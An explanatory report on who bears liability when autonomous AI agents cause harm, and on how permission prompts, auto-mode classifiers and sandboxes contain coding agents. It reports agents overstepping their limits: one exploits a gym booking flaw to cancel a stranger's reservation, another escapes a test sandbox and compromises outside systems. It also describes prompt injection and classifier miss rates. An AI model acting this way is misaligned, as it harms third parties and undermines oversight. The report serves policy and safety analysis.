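# How liability, procurement and contract terms shape security requirements for autonomous AI agents

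## What an AI agent is and who answers for it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with little or no approval of each step. Organisations use agents to sort support tickets, approve purchases and install software updates. An agent that makes a mistake can delete records, send money to the wrong person or break into a stranger's computer system. The law does not treat software as a person, so nobody can sue the agent, and a company or individual has to answer for the loss. Liability law and the contracts between the companies that build, sell and use the agent help determine who that is. Large purchasers and insurers add their own conditions. These rules and terms affect how safe the agent is, because a company that expects to pay for a failure has a reason to prevent it or to make its supplier prevent it.

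### How an agent differs from a chatbot

NIST, the US federal standards institute, gives a working definition of an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Such a system has at least one generative AI model, plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and some discretion over their use. The request covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and it excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously.

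A company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy, refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). The chatbot only produced text, and Air Canada's staff still decided whether to pay. An agent with access to the payment system could have sent the refund before anyone at the airline knew of the conversation.

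Ordinary software follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. With an agent, the user sets the goal and the AI chooses how to reach it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the user's freedom goal autonomy and the AI's freedom solution autonomy. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they force restarts. The same prompt can also lead to different actions on different days. Reed and colleagues think the comparison with supervising staff fails, because an agent is less predictable than an employee and may have a quite different tolerance for risk from the organisation that uses it.

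An agent also holds credentials, which are secret keys or tokens that work like passwords and let it into a customer database or a payment system. The agent can do anything its credentials permit, and so can anyone who hijacks it. The hijacker's actions will then appear in the logs as normal activity by a trusted identity. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring, so a reviewer may find a mistake only after the agent has repeated it many times.

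The technical answer is containment, which means limiting what an agent can reach or change. One form is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent's actions cannot affect the rest of the computer or network. Others are restricted credentials and blocked network access. A permission prompt, which asks a person to approve each action, is weaker protection because people who approve a machine's suggestions all day tend to start approving them without checking. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many commercial uses, including the one below, are already hard to reconcile with that advice.

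### One agent and its supply chain

An online retailer might use an agent for customer service. The agent reads complaints, looks up orders, edits account details and issues refunds. The retailer is the buyer, but it probably built very little of the system. A model provider trained the AI model and serves it over the internet. A vendor built the agent on top of that model and sells it. An integrator, usually a consultancy or IT firm, connected the agent to the retailer's order and payment systems. The agent can also affect the retailer's customers and third parties, meaning people with no contract with the vendor or the retailer. For example, a man who has never shopped there might start receiving someone else's parcels and payment demands because the agent typed his address into the wrong account.

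| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's known limits and failures, but not the retailer's refund rules | The model's training, its resistance to hidden instructions, the timing of new versions |
| Vendor | The agent's design and test results, but little of the model's training | The scaffolding, the tools on offer, default permissions and logging |
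| Integrator | How the agent connects to the retailer's systems | The access it sets up, the workflow, the points where a person takes over |
| Buyer | Its own policies, customers and complaints | Refund limits, staff review, the decision to switch the agent off |
| End customer | One conversation and one account | What he or she types |
| Third party | The damage | Nothing |

No single party in this chain sees all of it. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why a buyer may never learn of a risk. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when two suppliers' products are combined, and so stay hidden until the agent goes live. The buyer still has some control, however. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* lists what an organisation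 can decide when it deploys a bot for customers: whether the bot sits behind a login, which account information it can read, whether it can take actions, and which questions go to a person.

The EU's AI Act sorts the same companies into model providers, system providers and deployers. A system provider depends on what the model provider will disclose about the model's behaviour and limits, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, and some faults are easier to fix once in the model than separately in every product that uses it. ("Deployer" in the Act means the buyer. Reed and colleagues use the word for the vendor or integrator, so a reader of any contract or article in this area should check which company the word refers to.)

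Making responsibility follow control is an attractive rule, but it is often hard to apply. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) divides an AI system into layers and would hold liable whoever controls the layer that failed. Recording the buyer as the system's owner would not make it responsible for layers it cannot control. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommends much the same principle to companies that hire integrators, but acknowledges the difficulty. Poor data from the buyer, an unannounced change to the model and an outage in another system can all alter what an agent does, and no single party controls all of them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), as of October 2026 no legal regime apportioned responsibility among the parties involved, and no court had ruled on an agent's act as such. California's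 pending case against the OpenAI Foundation may become an early test.

### Three causes of the same loss

Suppose the retailer's agent has sent out thousands of dollars in refunds that nobody was owed. Who pays for the loss may depend on what caused it, even though it looks the same in the accounts regardless.

It could have been an attack. A fraudster might hide instructions in a complaint or an attached document to make the agent act against the retailer's wishes, which security specialists call prompt injection. Or a thief might steal the agent's access keys and use them without interacting with the agent.

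The cause could have been a configuration mistake. Perhaps the integrator gave the agent authority over every account when it needed only the one under discussion, or the retailer never set a limit on refunds. In either case, the agent worked as built, but someone had set its permissions too broadly.

Or the agent may have acted wrongly with no attacker and no obvious error in the settings. An agent told to close complaints quickly might refund everyone, because customers stop writing once they get their money back. NIST lists this risk of harm from an uncompromised model separately from attacks.

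A real case of the last kind came to light in Australia in August 2026. A man named Andrew asked his assistant, which ran on the open-source program OpenClaw and Anthropic's model Claude, to get him into a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether he could move up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling whose reservation, and tried cancelling that of the person in first place. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes the agent's message to him, "It actually went through." The agent could not put the other member back. International Business Times UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* noted that the weakness lay in the gym's booking software, not in the AI. The case thus involved a user, a free program, a model provider, a booking software supplier, and a stranger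 who lost a place and had agreed to none of it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classed the episode as specification gaming, which it defines as achieving an objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention.

A far larger incident followed the same pattern. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, an OpenAI agent got out of its controlled environment during a cyber security test, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, to complete its assigned task.

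The clearest guide to how the cause of harm affects liability comes from England. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how existing English law applies to harm from AI. It does not bind courts, but few cases exist and judges will probably read it. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the key passages. When a bad actor misuses an AI system, its developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. When the AI acts autonomously, liability is "highly likely", unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

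On that view, the vendor would want the refunds treated as an attack, while the retailer would want them treated as the agent's own doing. But the exception for preventable misuse could be wide, because a company that sets an agent's permissions can usually limit what a hijacker could do with them, and a court might ask why it did not. If the cause was a configuration mistake, responsibility would tend to fall on whoever made it. If that was the retailer, its claim against a supplier may shrink, because English courts can reduce damages, though not to zero, when the claimant was partly at fault.

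Many incidents will have more than one cause. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support-ticket agent much like the retailer's. An organisation adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker compromises that component. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A competent configuration would have stopped most of this attack. Dividing responsibility for such an incident requires good logs, but logs from several cooperating agents are often fragmentary. Asking the agent why it did something will not settle the matter either, as Reed and colleagues caution that a model's explanation of its own reasoning may be plausible and have no necessary connection with the truth.

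### Contract, tort and the terms that move a loss

Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the UKJT's two kinds of liability, contract and tort. Contract law enforces duties that a party has chosen to take on, generally only between the parties to the contract. Tort law imposes duties whether or not anyone agreed to them. The main tort here is negligence, where a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. Some torts impose strict liability, which is responsibility for harm without proof that anyone was careless. The usual example is liability for defective products.

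The retailer's customer can therefore rely on a contract with the retailer, and the retailer can rely on its contracts with the vendor and integrator. The man with someone else's parcels can sue only in tort. To win in negligence, he would have to show that a company in the chain owed him a duty of care and was careless. If nobody was at fault and nobody gave a warranty, the loss generally stays with whoever suffered it, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains.

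Between companies in the chain, five kinds of contract term do most of the work:

- A warranty is a promise that something is or will be so, with a remedy if it is not. "The agent will not issue a refund above $200 unless the buyer's staff approve it."
- A disclaimer is a refusal to promise quality or accept responsibility. "The vendor supplies the agent as is and does not promise that its actions will be correct."
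- An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims or events. "The vendor will pay any sum that the buyer owes to customers whose data the agent discloses."
- A liability cap is the most that a party must pay under the contract. "The vendor will pay no more in total than the buyer's fees for the past twelve months."
- A flow-down is a duty to impose the contract's requirements on one's own suppliers. "The vendor will hold its suppliers, including the model provider, to the security terms of this contract."

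A strict term can greatly reduce the protection a generous one gives. Say the retailer pays the vendor $60,000 a year and the agent sends out $400,000 in wrong refunds over a weekend, all of them above the $200 limit and none with approval. The vendor has broken its warranty, but the cap limits what it owes to $60,000, so the retailer absorbs at least $340,000. If the contract had the disclaimer instead of the warranty, the retailer might recover nothing. The indemnity does not help because it covers customers' claims over leaked data, not the retailer's own losses from refunds. Mayer Brown sees the same mismatch in integration deals, where fees may be modest compared with the harm an agent can do, and AI providers' indemnities are typically narrow and full of conditions.

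Even an indemnity that applies must be drafted carefully. Under US law, a party that must defend the other against a claim normally controls the defence but may still need the other's consent to settle, according to a Colorado Bar Association drafting guide (2020).

### Three sources of a safeguard

The vendor may have added the $200 approval rule voluntarily. The agencies' guidance recommends human approval for important decisions, along with isolation, narrow permissions and other measures, and a sensible developer may adopt them all. But the guidance isn't binding, so the vendor could remove the rule in the next release to make the product faster. Unless the vendor had promised to keep the rule or had a legal duty to do so, the retailer would have no grounds for complaint.

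The rule may instead be a duty owed to someone else, because a law requires it or the vendor warranted it. If the prompt then disappears, the retailer has a claim or a regulator has a case, subject to the liability cap and the disclaimer.

The rule may also be a condition of purchase or insurance. A government department can refuse to buy an agent that lacks the prompt, and an insurer can refuse to cover a company that runs one. Insurers have begun to sell such cover. PYMNTS reported that in May 2025 Lloyd's of London launched policies, through a start-up called Armilla, that pay for court claims against a business over an underperforming AI product. A safeguard is a security requirement if one party owes it to another under a law, a contract or a condition of this sort, but not if the developer merely chose it, even when the code is identical.

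## How much containment individual developers choose for themselves

When no law or contract requires a safeguard, the person running the agent decides how much protection to use. The best evidence on what people choose comes from software development. It made up nearly half of agents' tool use through Anthropic's public API in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A coding agent writes and edits programs and runs commands on the developer's computer. Those commands can delete files or change a live database without leaving a trace in the code that a colleague later reviews.

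A developer's choice of containment can also affect the retailer from the previous section. The integrator's programmer might use a coding agent while she connects the refund agent to the order system. One bad command from the coding agent could wipe the retailer's order records, even though the retailer had no part in choosing that agent's settings.

### Four ways to run a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers the four main choices, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the drawbacks of each. A developer can approve every action at a permission prompt, which keeps her in control but requires repeated clicking. She can let the agent work freely in a sandbox, which Anthropic calls safe but laborious because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. She can turn approval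 off, which requires no maintenance but gives no protection. Or she can let an automatic check decide, which Anthropic calls auto mode.

In auto mode, the agent may read files and edit the project it is working on without a check. A second AI model, called a classifier, reviews most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, and decides whether to block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user gets permission prompts again.

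Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. Anthropic considers auto mode a great improvement on having no approval at all, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads every approval prompt carefully.

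### What developers approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, so 39% is not a benchmark for how many commands they should refuse. It does suggest that they can pay attention when they have something substantial to read.

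Many users have stopped most permission prompts from appearing. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule by hand, which lets the agent run a certain kind of shell command without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. Each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it (the command never ran). The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in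 a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

The automatic check had let through only six of the commands that people refused. Adding these testers' approval to auto mode would therefore have contributed almost nothing, raising the total caught from 937 to 943. However, the testers had no project or data of their own at stake, and someone protecting their own company's database might check more carefully.

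Evidence from real sessions is consistent with this, but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode, differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

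Developers tend to give agents more freedom as they gain experience. The study that The Decoder describes drew on millions of interactions and found that new users let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but users interrupt only after the agent has started, which is too late if it has already deleted a table. Most of the data also predate auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026, so users who gave up approving each step generally had no automatic check to replace it.

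Anthropic produced all of these figures and sells the product whose new default they justify. Its case rests on output as well as safety. It reports that auto mode users at business customers complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes sent for review). The developer Simon Willison, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

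In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models let through only 0.09% of attacks on average even with approval switched off and no extra safeguards. Most of the resistance in the test came from the models, so the result shows little about how much auto mode's check adds.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

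Independent researchers have found the same habits, mostly by asking people about them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was nearly as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Only 53% of those surveyed restricted what their agents could access, and 20% logged or audited what the agents did.

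Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had grown less careful over time. Few people like to admit to growing less careful, and Salerno and colleagues think the last figure is probably too low.

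Settings files avoid the problem of self-reporting. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left public on GitHub. In 22.2% of them, the developer had let the agent delete files without asking. Only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding the agent to do something. Developers who publish their private settings may be less careful than most, and UpGuard sells security services, but neither is likely to explain such a large gap between permissions and prohibitions.

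In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some decided whether to approve each action, some relied on automatic review, and some set standing rules in advance. Deciding on each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than standing rules did, and automatic review blocked 14.5 points more. People who reviewed each action did slightly better than the automatic reviewer, the reverse of Anthropic's result.

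The most likely reason is that 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, and more than a third of them were for improper actions. A developer may see hundreds of prompts, almost none of them for dangerous actions. The standing rules did badly because people wouldn't commit to them. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 148 improper actions that went ahead under this system.

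Knowing about the danger does not seem to make developers more careful either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, against 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

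### Who sets the default

If people seldom look at individual approval prompts, the default setting matters a great deal. In March 2026, Claude Code required approval for each file change and shell command by default. Auto mode was then available only on Team plans, and an administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026).

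On August 14, 2026, Anthropic reversed this for individual and team plans, and new sessions began in auto mode unless the user had already set a different default. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through its API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, which Anthropic said gave their administrators time to review the change. From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the built-in default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or VS Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

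On the evidence above, the change probably made most users safer. But the supplier's decision also moved developers who never opened the settings from one kind of protection to another, and their employers' customers had no say in it.

Employers can take the decision away from both the developer and the supplier. An administrator can fix the starting mode for a whole organisation or disable auto mode entirely, and according to Anthropic's documentation, these managed settings override anything a user or project sets. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Users are also partly protected from other people's choices, because a shared code project can't switch someone who opens it into auto mode or turn off their approvals.

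### Which agents come with a sandbox

A sandbox doesn't rely on anyone paying attention, but whether a developer has one depends largely on which tool she picked. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agent systems as of July 2026.

| Agent system | Sandbox |
|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) | Built in for Linux, macOS and Windows |
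| OpenHands | Built in, through containers or remote workspaces |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Available, but the user must turn it on |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes | Depends on where the user runs the agent; Hermes has none when it runs directly on the user's computer |
| Pi | None, though users can add one as an extension |
| Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | None |

Building a sandbox into the tool takes thousands of lines of code, and Barbaste and colleagues conclude that having one depends on the developers' choice rather than the system's size. Hermes and OpenCode are among the larger systems, but their developers have put their effort into other safeguards, such as rules about which commands may run. Pi's developers left a sandbox out on principle, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

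A sandbox that protects only the user's computer doesn't stop an agent from doing harm on other systems it can reach. OpenClaw, the program in the Australian gym case, has no sandbox, but one of this kind wouldn't have saved the other member's place, because the agent did its damage on a booking system that its user had sent it to. Preventing that would have required a limit on what the agent could do to other people's bookings, and its user had little reason to set one.

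### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers choose different limits for their agents because each knows things about his own work that nobody drafting a general rule could know. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) gives examples from Anthropic's customers. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode, but goes back to reviewing each step when the agent comments on a colleague's code. Chad Kunsman at Gusto, a business software company, checks every action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

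They also value speed. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes to review. A rule requiring a person to approve every command would have stopped it within minutes. The vendor chose to feature these satisfied customers, but the time saved is real enough. Anthropic says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

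It is unclear whether most developers use local knowledge to decide how much freedom to give an agent. If they did, that freedom should depend heavily on the task. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy people granted, while differences between types of task explained only 2.1%. Much of the remaining variation could come from individuals making sensible distinctions of their own, which the survey couldn't separate from noise. Still, developers who granted more autonomy did not compensate with more safeguards.

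Anthropic has cited the weakness of human approval to argue against regulation, warning policymakers that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence supports that narrow point, since people required to approve more actions would mostly just click more often. But the argument doesn't apply to sandboxes or restricted credentials, which work whether or not anyone is paying attention. Willison reaches the same conclusion for his own work and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Many developers might not object, since 82.2% in Salerno and colleagues' survey were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment.

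### A private choice compared with a contractual duty

The integrator's programmer might always run her coding agent in a sandbox when she works on the retailer's order system, either by her own choice or because the integrator's contract with the retailer requires it. The retailer's records may be equally safe on any given day in both cases, but the contract gives the retailer a right to insist on the sandbox.

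The programmer can drop her own precaution whenever it gets in the way by changing a setting, unless her employer has fixed that setting. The employer can still change it, and the toolmaker can change the default. But the integrator needs the retailer's agreement to withdraw a promise, unless the contract lets the integrator change the terms alone.

Checking is hard in either case. The retailer can't see the programmer's settings, and because only a fifth of developers log or audit their agents' actions, her own employer may not be able to reconstruct them later. Published source code would show what a tool can do but not how she ran it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared five commercial agents with 21 proposed permission systems and found sizable gaps in transparency and user control, so the tools are not much help either. A contract can entitle the retailer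 to logs and proof of the settings, but one that only promises a sandbox gives it no way to check.

The two arrangements also differ in which losses are weighed. A programmer who chooses for herself weighs her time against the trouble that she or her employer would face. Kunsman described a similar calculation at Gusto, and added that "you're still responsible for what happens." Conscientious people do think about outsiders, but high stakes for others don't reliably produce more care. Wu and colleagues found that developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Anthropic's published scale of harm is similarly inward-looking. Its top score is for irreversible damage across a company, such as the leak of all its source code.

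A contractual promise makes the integrator responsible for part of the retailer's losses, which changes how much the integrator will spend on prevention. It doesn't make the integrator responsible for the losses of a third party, such as the man who receives someone else's parcels, unless the contract also has an indemnity that covers claims like his.

If the integrator never promised a sandbox, the retailer has no claim merely because the programmer dropped it, just as with the vendor's voluntary $200 approval rule. If the agent then deletes the order records, the retailer would have to show that the integrator breached a more general duty of care, and the programmer's decision might be useful evidence of that. If the integrator did promise the sandbox, the retailer can demand it back before any harm occurs. After a deletion, the retailer has to prove only that the integrator broke its promise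 and that this caused the loss, though any liability cap still applies.

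## Who pays by law when the contract is silent

A company can owe money for an agent's mistake without having promised anything. This depends first on the kind of loss. Legislators and courts give the strongest protection to people's bodies, then to their belongings and, in the EU from December 2026, to their private files. They are reluctant to make anyone pay a stranger for a purely financial loss, the kind an office agent mostly causes. The retailer with $400,000 in mistaken refunds therefore starts from a much weaker position than a customer injured by a faulty product.

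### Injury, belongings and private files in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It imposes strict liability on manufacturers, so victims have to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Software now counts as a product. The recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs before the articles, specifically name AI systems and cloud software, so a vendor is not exempt because it only rents out access to its agent.

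The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim uses the property only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work. If an agent wipes a woman's family photographs, its maker could have to pay to recover them, but she may have no loss to claim if she can restore them from a backup for free. National law can't cap total liability. The old €500 threshold for property claims also disappears (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026).

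ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that companies that sell somebody else's agent under their own brand count as manufacturers. They are liable for defects in software they didn't write. A model provider can be liable alongside the vendor if a fault in the model made the agent defective, and the victim can claim the whole sum from either. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative instead of suing abroad.

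A buyer or integrator can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying an agent outside the original maker's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker did not foresee, and creates a new danger or increases an existing one. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on a company's own data could qualify. An integrator that gives a question-answering bot the power to delete accounts might well meet the test too.

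Under the European Union directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A vendor cannot avoid liability by listing everything the agent might do wrong. Under recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Every agent makes some mistakes, but the directive sets no acceptable error rate, so judges will have to decide how many the public should expect.

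### Attacks, missing updates and proof

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thought a developer unlikely to be liable in England when a bad actor misuses its AI. The EU's Product Liability Directive is stricter on manufacturers. Weak security can itself be the defect, and if it is, the hacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a household agent obeyed instructions hidden in an email, its vendor would have to argue that the public can't expect an agent to resist them. The vendor could also argue that the scientific knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, but that defence looks weak because prompt injection is so well known. Finland doesn't allow this defence at all, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

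Manufacturers normally escape liability for defects that arise after sale, but software makers cannot use this defence while they can still supply updates. They are liable for damage caused by a faulty update or by the lack of one needed for safety, though the directive does not oblige them to issue updates. A customer who carelessly ignores an update may receive less compensation. The vendor of a cloud-based agent installs updates itself, so it cannot argue that the customer ignored one. It is probably also liable for changes to the underlying model if it authorised the model provider to make them.

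Victims of a faulty agent often won't know what went wrong. 24 Chasa's *Обезщетение ще има и за дефектен софтуер, ако ни навреди*, a Bulgarian newspaper article, gives the example of a voice assistant that turns the heating up to maximum and starts a fire. The householder can't tell whether the assistant misheard, the thermostat failed or someone hacked the system. Under the directive, she must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose necessary and proportionate evidence, such as logs and test results, including documents it has to compile for the purpose.

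If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, such as a legal requirement to keep logs. Once the householder proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works.

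The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, but it needs evidence to do so. A vendor that had no duty to keep logs and kept none has no logs to withhold from the court, but it also has little evidence that its agent behaved properly.

Germany has gone further, and its courts will be able to order disclosure from suppliers and software providers that are not parties to the case, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Someone who sues the vendor might obtain documents from the model provider this way. Third parties may still refuse to reveal their trade secrets, and the court does not presume a defect if a third party fails to disclose.

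Article 15 bars any contract term that limits or excludes a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so a disclaimer in the terms of service has no effect on that person's claim. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. For instance, a larger manufacturer that builds a small software firm's component into its product can agree in advance not to reclaim the money from that firm.

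### What the directive leaves out

Only individuals, or insurers and organisations acting in their place, can claim under the directive. The retailer cannot claim for any damage its agent does to its accounts. A vendor that sells only to businesses therefore has little exposure under the directive, unless its agent injures someone or damages a private person's property or data.

Self-employed people get partial protection. A freelance translator who uses her laptop for both work and watching films can claim for the laptop if a defective product ruins it, but not for any translations the product deletes. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) says the directive excludes only data used exclusively for work, but the directive has no such limit, and recital 22 expressly excludes data used partly for work.

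The directive also excludes pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property or data. An agent that books the wrong flight or pays the wrong person causes only this kind of loss. Computer Weekly points out that the rules don't cover bad career advice from a language model either. Other laws cover discrimination and leaks of personal data. The man who received someone else's parcels has no claim under the directive unless the payment demands made him medically ill, and the gym member who lost a place in a class has no claim under it either.

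Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. But when people assemble their own agent from a free program and a commercial model, as OpenClaw users do, there may be no manufacturer liable for the combination.

### A common deadline and an uneven start

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Some law firms still give the date as 10 December, following the original wording, which was corrected in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but recital 40 treats a substantially modified product as new from the time of the change. Makers may change an agent every few weeks, so one launched in 2025 could come under the new rules if it is substantially modified on or after 9 December 2026.

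Each member state must turn the directive into national law. Reed Smith found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Germany published its act on 27 October, and Latvia's parliament adopted its own on 29 October, according to the Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. Sweden will probably be late. A parliamentary committee backed the bill on 19 November, but the Riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives the proposed start date as 1 January 2027.

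Other countries were further behind. Austria's bill was still in consultation when Kosmo's *Schluss mit dem 500-Euro-Selbstbehalt* described it, and Bulgaria's amendments were still in consultation in November. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules under its post-Brexit arrangements, and Eversheds Sutherland reported no significant progress there as of September.

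These delays matter to victims because a person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. In a state that misses the deadline, an injured customer has to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. In some circumstances, she can seek compensation from the state for the delay.

### Security reports and the liability law that never passed

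The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, gives regulators a role before anyone sues. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or about a month after the notification for an incident. These duties also cover products already on sale. Most of the act's other requirements, including secure design, start in December 2027.

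The act would normally cover a coding agent that developers install on their computers. It generally would not cover a purely cloud-based service unless an installed product depends on it, so the retailer's refund agent may fall outside the act. The act also focuses on security failures, so if an agent sends wrong refunds with no attacker and no vulnerability involved, its vendor probably has nothing to report.

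The Cyber Resilience Act does not itself give victims a right to compensation. It can help them in a product liability case, because courts must consider security requirements when they decide whether a product is defective. Once the Act's design rules apply, a product that breaks a rule protecting against the damage the victim suffered could be presumed defective.

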